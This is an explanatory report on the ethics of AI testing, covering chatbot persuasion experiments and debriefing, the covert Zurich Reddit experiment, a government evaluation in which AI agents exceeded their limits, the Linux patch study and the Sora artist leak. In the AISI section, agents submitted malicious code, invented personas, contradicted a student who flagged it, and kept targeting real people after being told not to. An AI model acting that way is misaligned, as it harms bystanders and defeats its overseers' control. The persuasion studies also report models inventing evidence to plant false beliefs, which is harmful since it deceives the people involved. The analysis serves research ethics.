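The rule's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. A ten-minute chat about housing policy looks similar, but it may change a participant's political opinions, and none of the examples has a comparable effect.

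The lasting-impact condition concerns effects that are adverse and significant as well as lasting. If a participant is slightly more favourable to a tax policy a month later, a board could reasonably conclude that she was not harmed. But almost anyone would consider a lasting belief that the government is poisoning her from the air adverse, so a study that plants such a belief can qualify for the exemption only if debriefing is likely to correct it. Applying the exemption properly therefore requires someone to examine the evidence on debriefing, even though the exemption is meant to spare boards that kind of examination.

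The condition on deception covers only deception about the nature or purposes of the research. Sabour's team concealed its real purpose by telling participants that it was studying personalised AI-assisted decision-making. A University of Hong Kong committee approved that study, but an American team that wanted the exemption would have had to tell participants in advance that it would withhold something from them. It is less clear whether the condition covers the conspiracy experiments. A researcher could argue that false claims about aircraft are not claims about the research. A board could answer that a participant who thinks a chatbot is trying to inform her, when its instructions are to mislead her, is wrong about the nature of the research. The board's reading seems better, because otherwise the condition would protect people from a misleading study title but not from a misleading conversation.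 On that reading, a warning that information "might not be accurate" is probably too weak, since it does not tell people that anyone will mislead them on purpose.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's committee deemed the conspiracy experiments exempt, but the article does not name the exemption category. It was probably benign intervention, because the exemption for surveys and interviews covers asking people questions rather than trying to change their answers. Until the category is known, nobody should cite the decision as a precedent for letting models lie to participants.

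Chat logs also complicate the condition on records, because people reveal things about themselves as they talk. Hackenburg's 2026 team released only 24 example conversations, because transcripts often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Costello's team published all its conversations online. That may be fine for arguments about the moon landing, but in a study like Shen's, where people discuss loneliness or money, a board should ask what participants typed before it accepts that deleting their names has made the data anonymous.

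A participant who became 99 per cent sure of a conspiracy theory within minutes might well feel embarrassed to learn that a machine had made up the evidence. Researchers can soften this during the debriefing by telling her how many other participants' beliefs shifted in the same direction.

### Whether correction works

Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what was done and why, and correcting any false belief the study gave them. Costello's team did this in two stages. Everyone the model had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory first read that it might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim, and rated their belief a third time.

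The table gives average changes on 100-point scales. The conspiracy figures are relative to participants' starting points, and the political figures are relative to a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

| What participants met | Right after the conversation | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, arguing for a conspiracy theory | +13.6 | −5.8, straight after the correction |
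| Standard GPT-4o, arguing for a conspiracy theory | +11.9 | −3.2, straight after the correction |
| AI models on UK policy (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | +12.9 | +1.9, after 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders on UK policy (the same study) | +7.3 | +0.4, after 5 to 10 months (not statistically detectable) |

On these figures, participants believed the theory less after the correction than when they arrived. Corrections also reversed the effect in the fourth experiment, where three newer models had raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

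However, the third rating came minutes after the researchers had told people that the chatbot had probably lied to them, so anyone could guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Costello and colleagues report no follow-up weeks later, so their experiments can't show whether the false belief came back once people had forgotten the details of the correction.

Older research suggests that debriefing may not fully undo a false belief. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them invented scores. The researchers then explained that the scores meant nothing. Students given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students given low scores did. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how a discredited belief can persist, removed most of the effect.

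In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one withdrew this. Many readers went on using the cylinders to explain the fire, but did so less if the correction offered another cause. A correction is therefore stronger when it also explains what actually happened.

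Costello's debriefing had many of the features that these experiments support. The second conversation dealt with the particular claims each person had read and could supply other explanations, such as that the trails behind aircraft are condensation. The correction may well last, because the conversation resembled those that Costello and others used in an earlier experiment to argue people out of conspiracy theories, and those effects lasted at least two months. A follow-up survey after a month would show whether it did, at little cost. Hackenburg's 2026 team managed to question 2,782 people again after as long as ten months.

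Even a lasting correction may miss side effects. After talking to the model that argued for conspiracy theories, participants in the first experiment trusted AI more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also believed more strongly in conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned. The researchers measured trust and these other beliefs before and after the persuasive conversation, but after the correction they asked only about the theory discussed. Learning that a chatbot had lied may have brought trust back down, but it is less obvious that rebutting one theory would weaken belief in the others.

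In the first three experiments, only people whom the model had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received the corrective conversation. In the first two, the model that argued against conspiracy theories was also allowed to invent evidence. A fact-checking model later rated about 12 per cent of its relevant claims false in the first experiment and 4.5 per cent in the second. Some participants therefore left with a more accurate opinion supported by made-up facts. In the fourth experiment, the team corrected both groups, and the correction did not undo the drop in belief among people who had heard arguments against a theory. This makes it hard to justify leaving anyone out of the correction in future studies.

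People who leave early miss the debriefing. In the second and third of Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, about 3 per cent of participants, or roughly 1,400 people, dropped out between assignment to a group and the final questions. Some were presumably partway through a persuasive conversation. An online study could send a written correction through the recruitment platform to anyone who drops out, and could also show it when someone presses the button to quit.

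A practical way to find the participants who need most help is to compare each person's belief ratings from before and after the conversation, and give more time to those whose beliefs moved furthest. Scanning transcripts for manipulative language is less reliable. Shen and colleagues tested four automated methods for doing this and found that their ratings did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Participants' own impressions are also a poor guide. In Hackenburg's 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

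Other papers give few details about debriefing. Sabour's team explained the study's real purpose, described the best choice in each scenario and gave participants someone to contact, but did not have them rate the options again. Shen's participants received a full debriefing on the incentives but also did not rate their beliefs again. Hackenburg's 2025 article mentions a debrief without describing its content, and the methods section of the 2026 comparison does not mention one.

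### When there is nothing to correct

Researchers can use a debriefing to explain that aircraft trails are condensation, but not to give a participant the correct view on immigration. If a chatbot moves her ten points towards a policy using only accurate claims, the researchers have changed her politics and have no false claims to correct.

Much of the belief change fades over time. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 comparison, about a seventh of the AI models' effect remained after five to ten months. A lasting shift of two points is small for one person, but an average of that size can hide much larger shifts in some people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people report their beliefs after each message. Roughly half barely changed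 their beliefs, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted.

A team could try to reverse a participant's shift in belief by having a second chatbot argue the other side until her rating returned to where it started. This would be another attempt to persuade her, and it would treat her first answer as the right one, though she may have taken it from a newspaper headline the day before. Some participants will also have changed their minds because they heard a good argument, and undoing that change would do them a disservice.

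Researchers can restore the participant's ability to judge for herself. They can tell her that they chose which side the chatbot argued, correct any false claims it made, show her the best arguments it left out, and let her see her ratings from before and after. If she sees that her rating rose from 40 to 65 and is content with the change, the new opinion is more her own than it was before the debriefing. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of debriefing on political views. Researchers could easily compare it with an ordinary debriefing by giving each to a different group and asking both groups a month later how they feel about having taken part.

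These studies must rely more on consent because correcting participants' beliefs afterward is less effective. A consent form for a political study can state that the chatbot will try to change the participant's opinion and that part of the change may last for months. This disclosure would spoil a study of chatbots that hide their aims, but it should do little damage to a study of open argument, since people who talk to a canvasser also know what the canvasser wants.

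Persuasion experiments can affect public opinion as well as individual participants. The 2025 team balanced its issues between left and right, so any remaining shifts should have roughly cancelled out. In the 2026 comparison, which used ten policy positions, the arguments always supported the same side of each one. Studies with several thousand participants can't move national opinion by much, but a much larger one that pushed in one direction just before a referendum might. A board could ask the team running such a study to balance the sides or wait until after the vote.

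The problem is most serious when the experiment concerns a personal decision. Moore's team asked 106 people to bring a real decision they were facing, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 then argued against whichever option each person favored, and on average it shifted them toward the other. No expert could tell these participants which choice was correct, and a decision like this, unlike an opinion about tax, could cost someone a salary within the week. Participants need to know that the model would have argued the opposite if they had leaned the other way. It would also be sensible to ask them to wait a few days before acting on the conversation, and to contact them afterwards to find out what they did.

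Something similar applies when persuasion costs people money. In the last of Hackenburg's 2026 experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who talked to the AI model gave about 21 pence more than a control group. A debriefing could offer to return the donation. Very few people might accept, but the offer would make the gift more clearly voluntary, and researchers could learn from how many accepted.

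### Do ethical limits hide the danger?

Some researchers think experiments like these understate what manipulative AI could do, because of the precautions that make them ethically acceptable. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that controlled scenarios may not capture the complexity of real life, and that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. They excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness, and used imaginary purchases so that nobody lost money. Costello's team would not induce people to publish posts in favour of conspiracy theories, so it asked them to write mock posts and say how likely they would be to share them. A real manipulator, not bound by these precautions, could target people who are ill or lonely and keep at it for months.

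In Sabour's financial scenarios, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option, although the association was weak. If the people excluded by screening tend to have lower self-esteem, the study probably left out some of the people who are easiest to manipulate.

But other features of the same experiments push the estimates up. An imaginary purchase protects participants but gives them little reason to resist bad advice, and many would presumably be more careful with their own savings. Costello's team recruited only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, who have more room to move than convinced believers or sceptics. Participants were also paid for their attention. Conversations in the 2026 comparison lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through them outside a paid survey. We can't tell from these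 studies alone whether the net error is upwards or downwards. It probably differs between an unfamiliar chatbot arguing about rail policy and a companion app that someone confides in every night.

Even if the experiments understate the danger, that would not by itself justify relaxing the limits. A regulator who learns that a commercial model can raise belief in a conspiracy theory by 23 points in one short conversation, with people who had read a warning, already has a strong reason to act. As with uplift studies, a riskier experiment is worth considering only if a higher figure would change the decision. In persuasion experiments, however, the participants would bear most of the danger.

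Researchers can also make studies more realistic without making them much more dangerous. The charity experiment used real money, but too little for anyone to miss. Shen's participants discussed everyday questions with a chatbot that knew something about them. Researchers could test whether effects build up by running repeated short sessions, with a debriefing after each one and a rule for stopping if someone's beliefs moved too far. For people with depression or severe loneliness, it is safer to start by asking those who already use companion chatbots for permission to study their existing conversations. They have already been exposed to whatever influence those products have, and the research would not add to it.

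## People drawn into AI tests without their knowledge

AI tests affect some people who were never asked to take part. Unwitting subjects are people whose reactions investigators study without telling them. Research bystanders are non-participants whom a study may affect or harm, by accident or because the organisers took too little care. Unwitting subjects usually meet the definition of human subjects, so a review board can protect them, but bystanders usually have no board looking after their interests and no one to contact.

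### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

People post an opinion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them. The forum has about 3.8 million members and bans undisclosed AI-generated comments.

A University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies on Reddit's r/changemyview forum from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments. The team told nobody on the forum until the experiment was over.

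The forum's moderators announced the experiment to members on 26 April 2025, in a post that AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. They reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. Some replies were also tailored to the person being answered. A language model guessed that person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and the model writing the reply received these guesses. According to press reports, the researchers told the profiling model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent, which was untrue.

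The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that about 18 per cent of the personalised replies earned a delta, compared with roughly 3 per cent for ordinary users. The rate was about 17 per cent for replies based only on the post and 9 per cent for replies from a model trained on the forum's past successes. These differences are large, but they can't be credited to the quality of the arguments alone, because some readers may have been persuaded by the writer's claim to have lived through the thing under discussion.

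The university later told reporters that its ethics committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" when it reviewed the plans in spring 2024. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, because Swiss law requires an ethics committee's authorisation for research on diseases and on the human body, but not for a study of online argument.

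The researchers knowingly broke the forum's rule. The committee had seen a plan for arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee. They had applied under a provision for groups of studies whose details were not yet settled. The moderators thought this provision was open to abuse.

The researchers disclosed the study to the moderators in March 2025, as set out in their protocol. They apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university and asked for a public apology, an internal review and a recommendation against publication. The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. It declined to oppose publication, saying that the study yielded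 important insights and that risks such as trauma were minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval.

Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025) and said it was making "formal legal demands" of the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Within days, the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish and that it would investigate further. Neither the investigation nor the legal demands seem to have led to a published decision.

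### Could a board have waived consent?

The Common Rule did not bind the Zurich team, but it offers a useful test because it sometimes lets investigators study people without asking them. An American team could not have used the exemption for benign behavioural interventions, which requires participants to agree in advance. It would have needed a waiver under section 46.116(f), for which a board must find that:

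1. the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
2. the investigators could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
3. if it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably carry it out without using that information in identifiable form;
4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

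The minimal-risk condition compares a study's risks with those of ordinary life, and people on Reddit ordinarily meet strangers who argue with them and sometimes lie. A reply about tax policy would easily meet the condition. A reply from a model posing as a trauma counsellor to someone who has written about abuse is much harder to justify, because that person might act on the advice. The researchers lowered the risk by checking every comment for harm before posting it, but they still let the model pose as a rape victim. They could probably have met the condition by avoiding sensitive topics and forbidding the model to invent a life story.

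The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Labeling each reply would have done so if the aim was to measure covert persuasion, but the team could have asked for consent beforehand. It could have invited members to join a panel, telling them that an AI model might reply to their posts at some point in the next six months without identifying itself. Volunteers would have known about the deception in general without knowing when it was happening. Fewer people would have taken part, and they might have been more alert than other members, but the study would still have been practicable.

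The moderators say they would have refused permission, but an expected refusal shouldn't count as a reason not to ask, even if it would have made the study impracticable. If it did count, investigators would need consent only from people who were sure to give it.

The condition on identifiable information depends on whether a Reddit username identifies anyone. Most usernames are pseudonyms, and the posts were public, so a board might decide the condition did not apply. But a profile that combines someone's age, ethnicity and location with years of their comments could reveal who they are. The team needed posting histories only for the personalised replies, which by its own figures did hardly better than replies based on the post alone.

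The condition on rights and welfare is the hardest to meet. Members had chosen a forum that promised them human opponents in its rules, and the experiment worked only because they relied on that promise. If the waiver takes away a protection that people deliberately sought, it is hard to see how it leaves their rights and welfare unaffected. A board could, however, read "rights" narrowly and say that a forum rule creates no legal right.

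The researchers also did too little to inform people afterwards. They told the moderators, who told the community about a month later and listed 13 accounts that were still active. Reddit had already removed others, so members who had argued with those accounts might never have found out. The team had the usernames of everyone it replied to and could have sent each person the full exchange and an explanation.

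A board could perhaps have granted a waiver for a narrower study that used no personas or profiling and notified each subject at the end, but it should not have granted one for the study the team ran. Changing the method would have violated the Common Rule in any case, because investigators may not alter approved research without the board's agreement unless they have to remove an immediate hazard to subjects.

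### The defence of secrecy

The researchers had a reasonable scientific case for running their experiment on r/changemyview. Unlike paid volunteers, the people there had come for their own reasons and could scroll past any comment. If governments want to know whether hidden AI accounts can sway an online debate, a field experiment gives more direct evidence than a survey. The posters had also invited others to try to change their views.

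The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. In OpenAI's test, models wrote replies to old posts and evaluators judged how persuasive they were. This method harms nobody on the forum, but it doesn't measure whether the replies change anyone's mind. The Zurich experiment did add something new, despite the moderators' claim, because it tested persuasion on the live forum. Whether that justified experimenting on people without their consent depends on how much of the same evidence a consenting panel could have provided, which was probably most of it.

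Breaking a platform's rules does not by itself make a study unethical. Economists have sent employers fictitious job applications that differ only in whether the name sounds Black or white, without the employers' consent. Many people accept these studies because employers who discriminate would hide it if warned, and because employers hold power over applicants. The members of r/changemyview, whom the Zurich team studied, were not suspected of any wrongdoing. The rule the team broke was also meant to protect those members, unlike a rule that a company writes to keep researchers from examining its own conduct. When Facebook altered its users' feeds, it could at least point to terms they had accepted, whereas the Zurich team was violating the terms that applied to it.

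The claim of low risk to each person may well be right for most of them, but it leaves out the harm to trust, which nobody experiences as a distinct injury. Because of the study, readers may suspect that the next man who writes on the forum about being abused as a teenager is a machine, even if he never encountered one of the researchers' accounts. A board might leave him out of its assessment because he is a bystander.

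Researchers who want permission for better experiments have an interest in condemning this one, because online communities that have been deceived once are likely to refuse the next team that asks properly. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical without qualification and argue for transparent experiments.

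The moderators thought that letting the team publish would encourage others, while the university thought that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. The members bore the burden of an experiment that never went through peer review, but press coverage of the draft still spread its main figures. A journal could publish such results with a prominent notice about how the researchers obtained them, but this would give a team that breaks the rules most of the reward it wanted.

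### Strangers contacted by a government test

In the summer of 2026, AISI, the British government's AI testing body, had AI agents attempt a cyber security challenge. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations.

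The most serious case involved a small open-source network-scanning program on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The program's two maintainers, who decide which changes to accept from strangers, received a proposed change containing malicious code. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, an invented engineer vouched for the change, and other invented people emailed both maintainers. The agent seems to have picked the program by mistake, treating it as related to the challenge.

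Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to help with after more than 20 companies had rejected him for internships. He noticed the malicious code and posted a public warning. Two accounts then told him he was wrong, giving detailed explanations. He began to wonder whether he was "wrongly accusing someone", according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story. He checked with a chatbot and stood by his warning, and the program's creator rejected the change. Demir believed he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

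Another member of the public opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment built for that purpose, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

AISI says that its investigation found no real-world harm. This is fair if harm means compromised software or stolen data, but it leaves out what happened to Demir. He spent time in a dispute caused by a government test and saw two apparent colleagues contradict him publicly on a site that some employers use to judge programmers. His loss was small and he came out of it well, but someone less confident might have deleted the warning and apologised to the attacker.

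AISI's monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI informed GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with, and contacted other affected parties. It published its account on 4 August, using labels instead of names for the people involved, and said it intended to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, conduct an independent review. In the post, AISI explains at length what it will change but does not apologise to the people affected or mention compensation, though it may have apologised to them privately.

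*For the General Counsel*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, warns that other organisations may have no comparable process for notifying third parties. The question also now extends beyond one test. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the UK's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), listed OpenAI and Anthropic alongside AISI as organisations whose agents had gone beyond what their operators intended that summer. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity connected with its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

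### Was the maintainer a human subject?

Even if the Common Rule had applied, the maintainer would probably not have counted as a human subject. The test was a systematic investigation, and it arguably sought generalizable knowledge, since AISI publishes findings about what advanced models can do. But no investigator at AISI wrote to the maintainer or knew that an agent was doing so. An agent that a researcher has set to work could count as the researcher's instrument, as an automated questionnaire does, but researchers choose who receives a questionnaire, and AISI chose nobody. Its researchers were also gathering information about models, and the maintainer's replies were useful to them only as part of the record of what the agent did.

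The maintainers could become research subjects after the incident is over. If someone at AISI went through the logs to learn which kinds of false identity make maintainers hesitate, the maintainers' behaviour would be the data. Their public GitHub comments are probably not private information, but their answers to an email would be. An outside academic who did the same analysis using only the public thread might not need a review.

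An evaluator that knows its agents sometimes write to strangers can't describe the strangers' involvement as unforeseen if it gives the agents open internet access again in the next test. If it does this partly to see whether the agents can persuade people, it is running a covert persuasion experiment, and the maintainers are unwitting subjects, as the members of r/changemyview were.

### Test patches sent to Linux maintainers

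Researchers at the University of Minnesota had already experimented on open-source maintainers deliberately. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu used false names to send a handful of small changes to the maintainers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Some of the changes would have introduced security flaws. They wanted to show that an attacker could slip flaws into open-source software this way. They said they planned to warn a maintainer as soon as one approved a bad change, and to supply a correct version, so that no flaw would reach users.

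The researchers did not consult their university's review board beforehand. The board later determined that the work was not human research, and the researchers explained that they had studied the patching process, not the behaviour of individuals. This argument depends on whom the information is "about", and it looks weak here because the process consisted of people reading a change and deciding whether to trust it, and the experiment could succeed only by fooling them.

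The dispute broke out in April 2021, when another student in the group submitted poor-quality changes and a senior Linux developer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, suspected another experiment. He barred the university from contributing. The researchers published an apology, admitting that they had not asked permission because doing so would have put the maintainers on the lookout. They also withdrew their paper from a leading security conference.

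Linux developers then re-examined 435 earlier contributions from people at the university. They found that the great majority were sound, and that maintainers had rejected or ignored all of the invalid changes in the original experiment. So the software was safe, and the main harm was the time maintainers lost, mostly after the experiment, because they no longer knew which contributions to trust. A review board that asked only whether a flaw might reach users would have missed that harm.

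| | Reddit members | Linux maintainers | People AISI's agents contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the organisers plan the contact? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did a board or committee review it beforehand? | Yes, but not the later change of method | No | AISI's account mentions none |
| Who told the people affected? | The forum's moderators | The researchers | AISI and GitHub |
| Apology | For breaking the forum's rule | Open letter to the Linux community | None in the published account |
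| What changed afterwards | Formal warning, promise of stricter review, paper not published | Paper withdrawn | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring |

When an organisation tests whether its staff fall for fraudulent emails, a manager approves the simulated attack and the staff do not know when it will come. Similarly, the Minnesota researchers could have asked a few senior Linux developers for permission without telling the maintainers who would review the changes. Individual maintainers would still not have consented, but someone accountable to them could have set limits or refused.

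### The Menlo Report

Computer security researchers have had guidance on bystanders since 2012, when the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, whose lead authors were David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally. It applies the three Belmont principles to research on computers and networks and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest, which calls for legal diligence, transparency and accountability.

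The Menlo Report's most useful change for AI testing is to extend respect for persons to people whom research affects but does not target. It asks researchers to begin by identifying everyone with a stake in the work, including the owners of the networks and services it passes through. The report also suggests that reviewers ask whether a study could harm people, and not just whether it has human subjects, so it hardly matters whether the GitHub maintainer legally counts as one.

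By these principles, AISI did best on transparency. It reported the incident within about a week and described its own mistakes, including being too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It did worst on anticipating harm. Both open-source cases also raise a concern about justice, because maintainers are often unpaid volunteers, while governments, companies and the public benefit from the tests. However, the Menlo Report is not binding by itself, and an evaluator can endorse it without giving bystanders anyone to complain to.

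An evaluator is responsible for the attacks it causes, even if open-source maintainers already face so many malicious strangers that a few more would add little to their burden. AISI's findings do help to protect maintainers, but AISI could have learned most of the same things on a copy of GitHub with no real people in it.

### What a duty to bystanders would require

Preparation matters most, because bystanders can't refuse something they don't know about. Evaluators should list the people and services their agents could reach, and block every outside connection the task doesn't need. AISI now intends to require staff to justify internet access each time. If agents need people to talk to, evaluators can hire maintainers who agree to the role, which would make them ordinary participants. Evaluators should also check that the task is solvable, since AISI found that some of its instructions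 had misled the agent into concluding that it could not succeed within the rules.

Evaluators cannot rely on the model's judgement to protect people outside the test. In follow-up experiments, AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, that its target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. The model attacked no less often, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. An instruction to leave strangers alone is still worth including, but evaluators should assume that it will fail.

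While a test is running, a person or a program should watch for messages to anyone outside it and have the authority to halt the run at once. AISI had only general security monitoring, which detected unusual data transfers days after the unsanctioned actions began. Runs should stop at the first such message because a researcher who sees an agent writing to a stranger may be tempted to let an interesting exchange continue, which would make the stranger the subject of an experiment that no board has approved.

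Afterwards, each person the test reached should hear about it individually and soon, without waiting for the investigation to finish. They need to know that they were dealing with a machine, who was running it, what it was trying to get them to do, and whether they should check their computer or change a password. If the evaluator has only a username, the platform can pass the message on. This resembles debriefing, but the person did not volunteer and may not want a long conversation with the people responsible. If the agent contradicted someone in public, as it did Demir, the evaluator should post a correction in the same place, provided the person agrees.

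The evaluator should also apologise. Organisations sometimes avoid apologising for fear of admitting liability, but under the Compensation Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. Payment for lost time is harder to work out, though the sums would be small. A maintainer who spent six hours dealing with a false contribution could reasonably claim for that time at a programmer's rate, plus the cost of having a machine checked. The evaluator should pay because it chose the conditions of the test, and it can settle with the model's developer later.

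Outsiders can learn from these incidents only if evaluators record them in a comparable way. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices covering "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent takes significant action beyond its limits without anyone directing it to. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues for standard reports of near misses that state the task, the boundary crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. TechRadar reports that British ministers are considering rules on disclosing AI incidents. A report to a regulator might not reach the people affected, so any such rule should also require evaluators to notify them and to record what happened to them under "effects", even when no system was damaged.

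## Pay, secrecy and unpaid early access

The strangers in these incidents lost time to tests they had never joined. People who agree to test an AI system can also get a bad deal, because the organisers pay them too little or the terms stop them from talking about what happened.

To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2005). The victim may consent and even gain. Suppose a driver stuck in a snowstorm agrees to pay ten times the usual price for a tow. She is better off than if she had spent the night in her car, but the tow company has still exploited her. Most philosophers think such a deal is exploitative because it is unfair in some way, according to the encyclopedia's current entry.

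Undue inducement occurs when an offer is so large that it clouds a person's judgement, and she accepts risks she would otherwise have refused. An offer is not an undue inducement just because it changes her mind, since every wage does that. Undue inducement also differs from coercion, because she can turn the offer down and be no worse off than before.

If a developer offers $15 an hour for two weeks of writing self-harm prompts, a reviewer worried about exploitation will want to raise the rate, while one worried about undue inducement may want to keep it low. Resnik (2015), in *Bioethical Issues in Providing Financial Incentives to Research Participants*, lists both worries among the ethical concerns about paying research subjects.

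The evidence suggests that underpayment is a more common problem than undue inducement. Relias Media's *Paying Participants?* describes two trials, one on giving up smoking and one on getting patients to walk, in which researchers randomly offered patients nothing, a smaller sum or a larger one ($500 in the first trial and $300 in the second). They found no evidence of undue inducement. In *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, an open letter in Bioethics Today, 64 specialists and patient advocates argue that money rarely unduly influences adults who can consent for themselves. But medical trials that offer a few hundred dollars are weak evidence of how someone behind on her rent would respond to an offer of money for reading graphic abuse.

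A reviewer who thinks that fair pay for a task would cloud people's judgement should ask the developer to make the task safer. Cutting the pay doesn't reduce the danger, and the people most likely to accept the lower rate are those who need money most. The Kenyan raters who labelled abuse for OpenAI's filter were paid too little for the money to cloud their judgement.

### The Sora leak

In February 2024 OpenAI announced Sora, a model that makes short videos from written descriptions, and began giving artists free early access to it. By December, more than 300 people in over 60 countries had sent the model more than 500,000 requests, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024).

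On 26 November some of the artists put a public interface to Sora on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, so that anyone could make videos with it. In an accompanying open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them early testers, red-teamers and creative partners, but was using them for "art washing", by which they meant persuading the public that Sora was useful to artists. Fewer than 20 named artists and groups signed, along with some anonymous testers.

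The artists complained that hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for OpenAI, a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI would choose a few of them by competition and screen their films, for what the artists called minimal compensation. OpenAI also had to approve every video before an artist could share it. The signatories did not object to AI as an artistic tool, and they recommended several open-source video models.

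OpenAI shut the interface after three hours by suspending early access for all the artists. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) counted 217 videos made by then. Artnet News' *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter* reported that the artists had leaked Sora's code, but this seems to be a mistake. *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reported that they had released only a way to use the model, not its code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI could turn off this interface, but a developer can't take back weights once they are public.

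A spokesperson told Goldman that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". OpenAI said it was glad to give the artists free access and would keep supporting them through grants and events. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reported that OpenAI required the artists only to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details.

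OpenAI released Sora to paying customers on 9 December, 13 days after the leak. OpenAI's *Sora is here* lists the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area as places where it was not yet available, so some of the testers presumably could not use the product they had helped to improve. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes work with internal red-teamers and a first release by limited invitation. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change to the terms it offers artists.

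In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora altogether. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the last day for the interface for software developers. Neither account connects the closure with the protest.

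### Testers, publicists, customers or subjects?

The artists were certainly testers. OpenAI drew the prompts for its internal safety evaluations from the artists' requests, attacks by red-teamers, and text written by GPT-4, so an artist who only tried to make a film may have helped to build a safety test. OpenAI lists its external red-teamers separately, as people in nine countries who tested more than 15,000 videos. The artists were therefore probably not red-teamers in the company's sense, despite what the invitation promised.

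The early-access users also resembled customers in a market study, because they were the kind of people OpenAI hoped to sell to, though they had paid nothing. OpenAI learned from them that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, and decided to let paying users download videos without one.

Whether the artists were publicity partners depends on why OpenAI wanted to approve their videos. A company with an unreleased video model has a good reason to stop a convincing fake of a politician from circulating, but that reason does not apply to harmless work such as a film about a balloon. If OpenAI approved flattering work and held back harmless work that made Sora look bad, the artists' description was right, but no public record shows what it refused.

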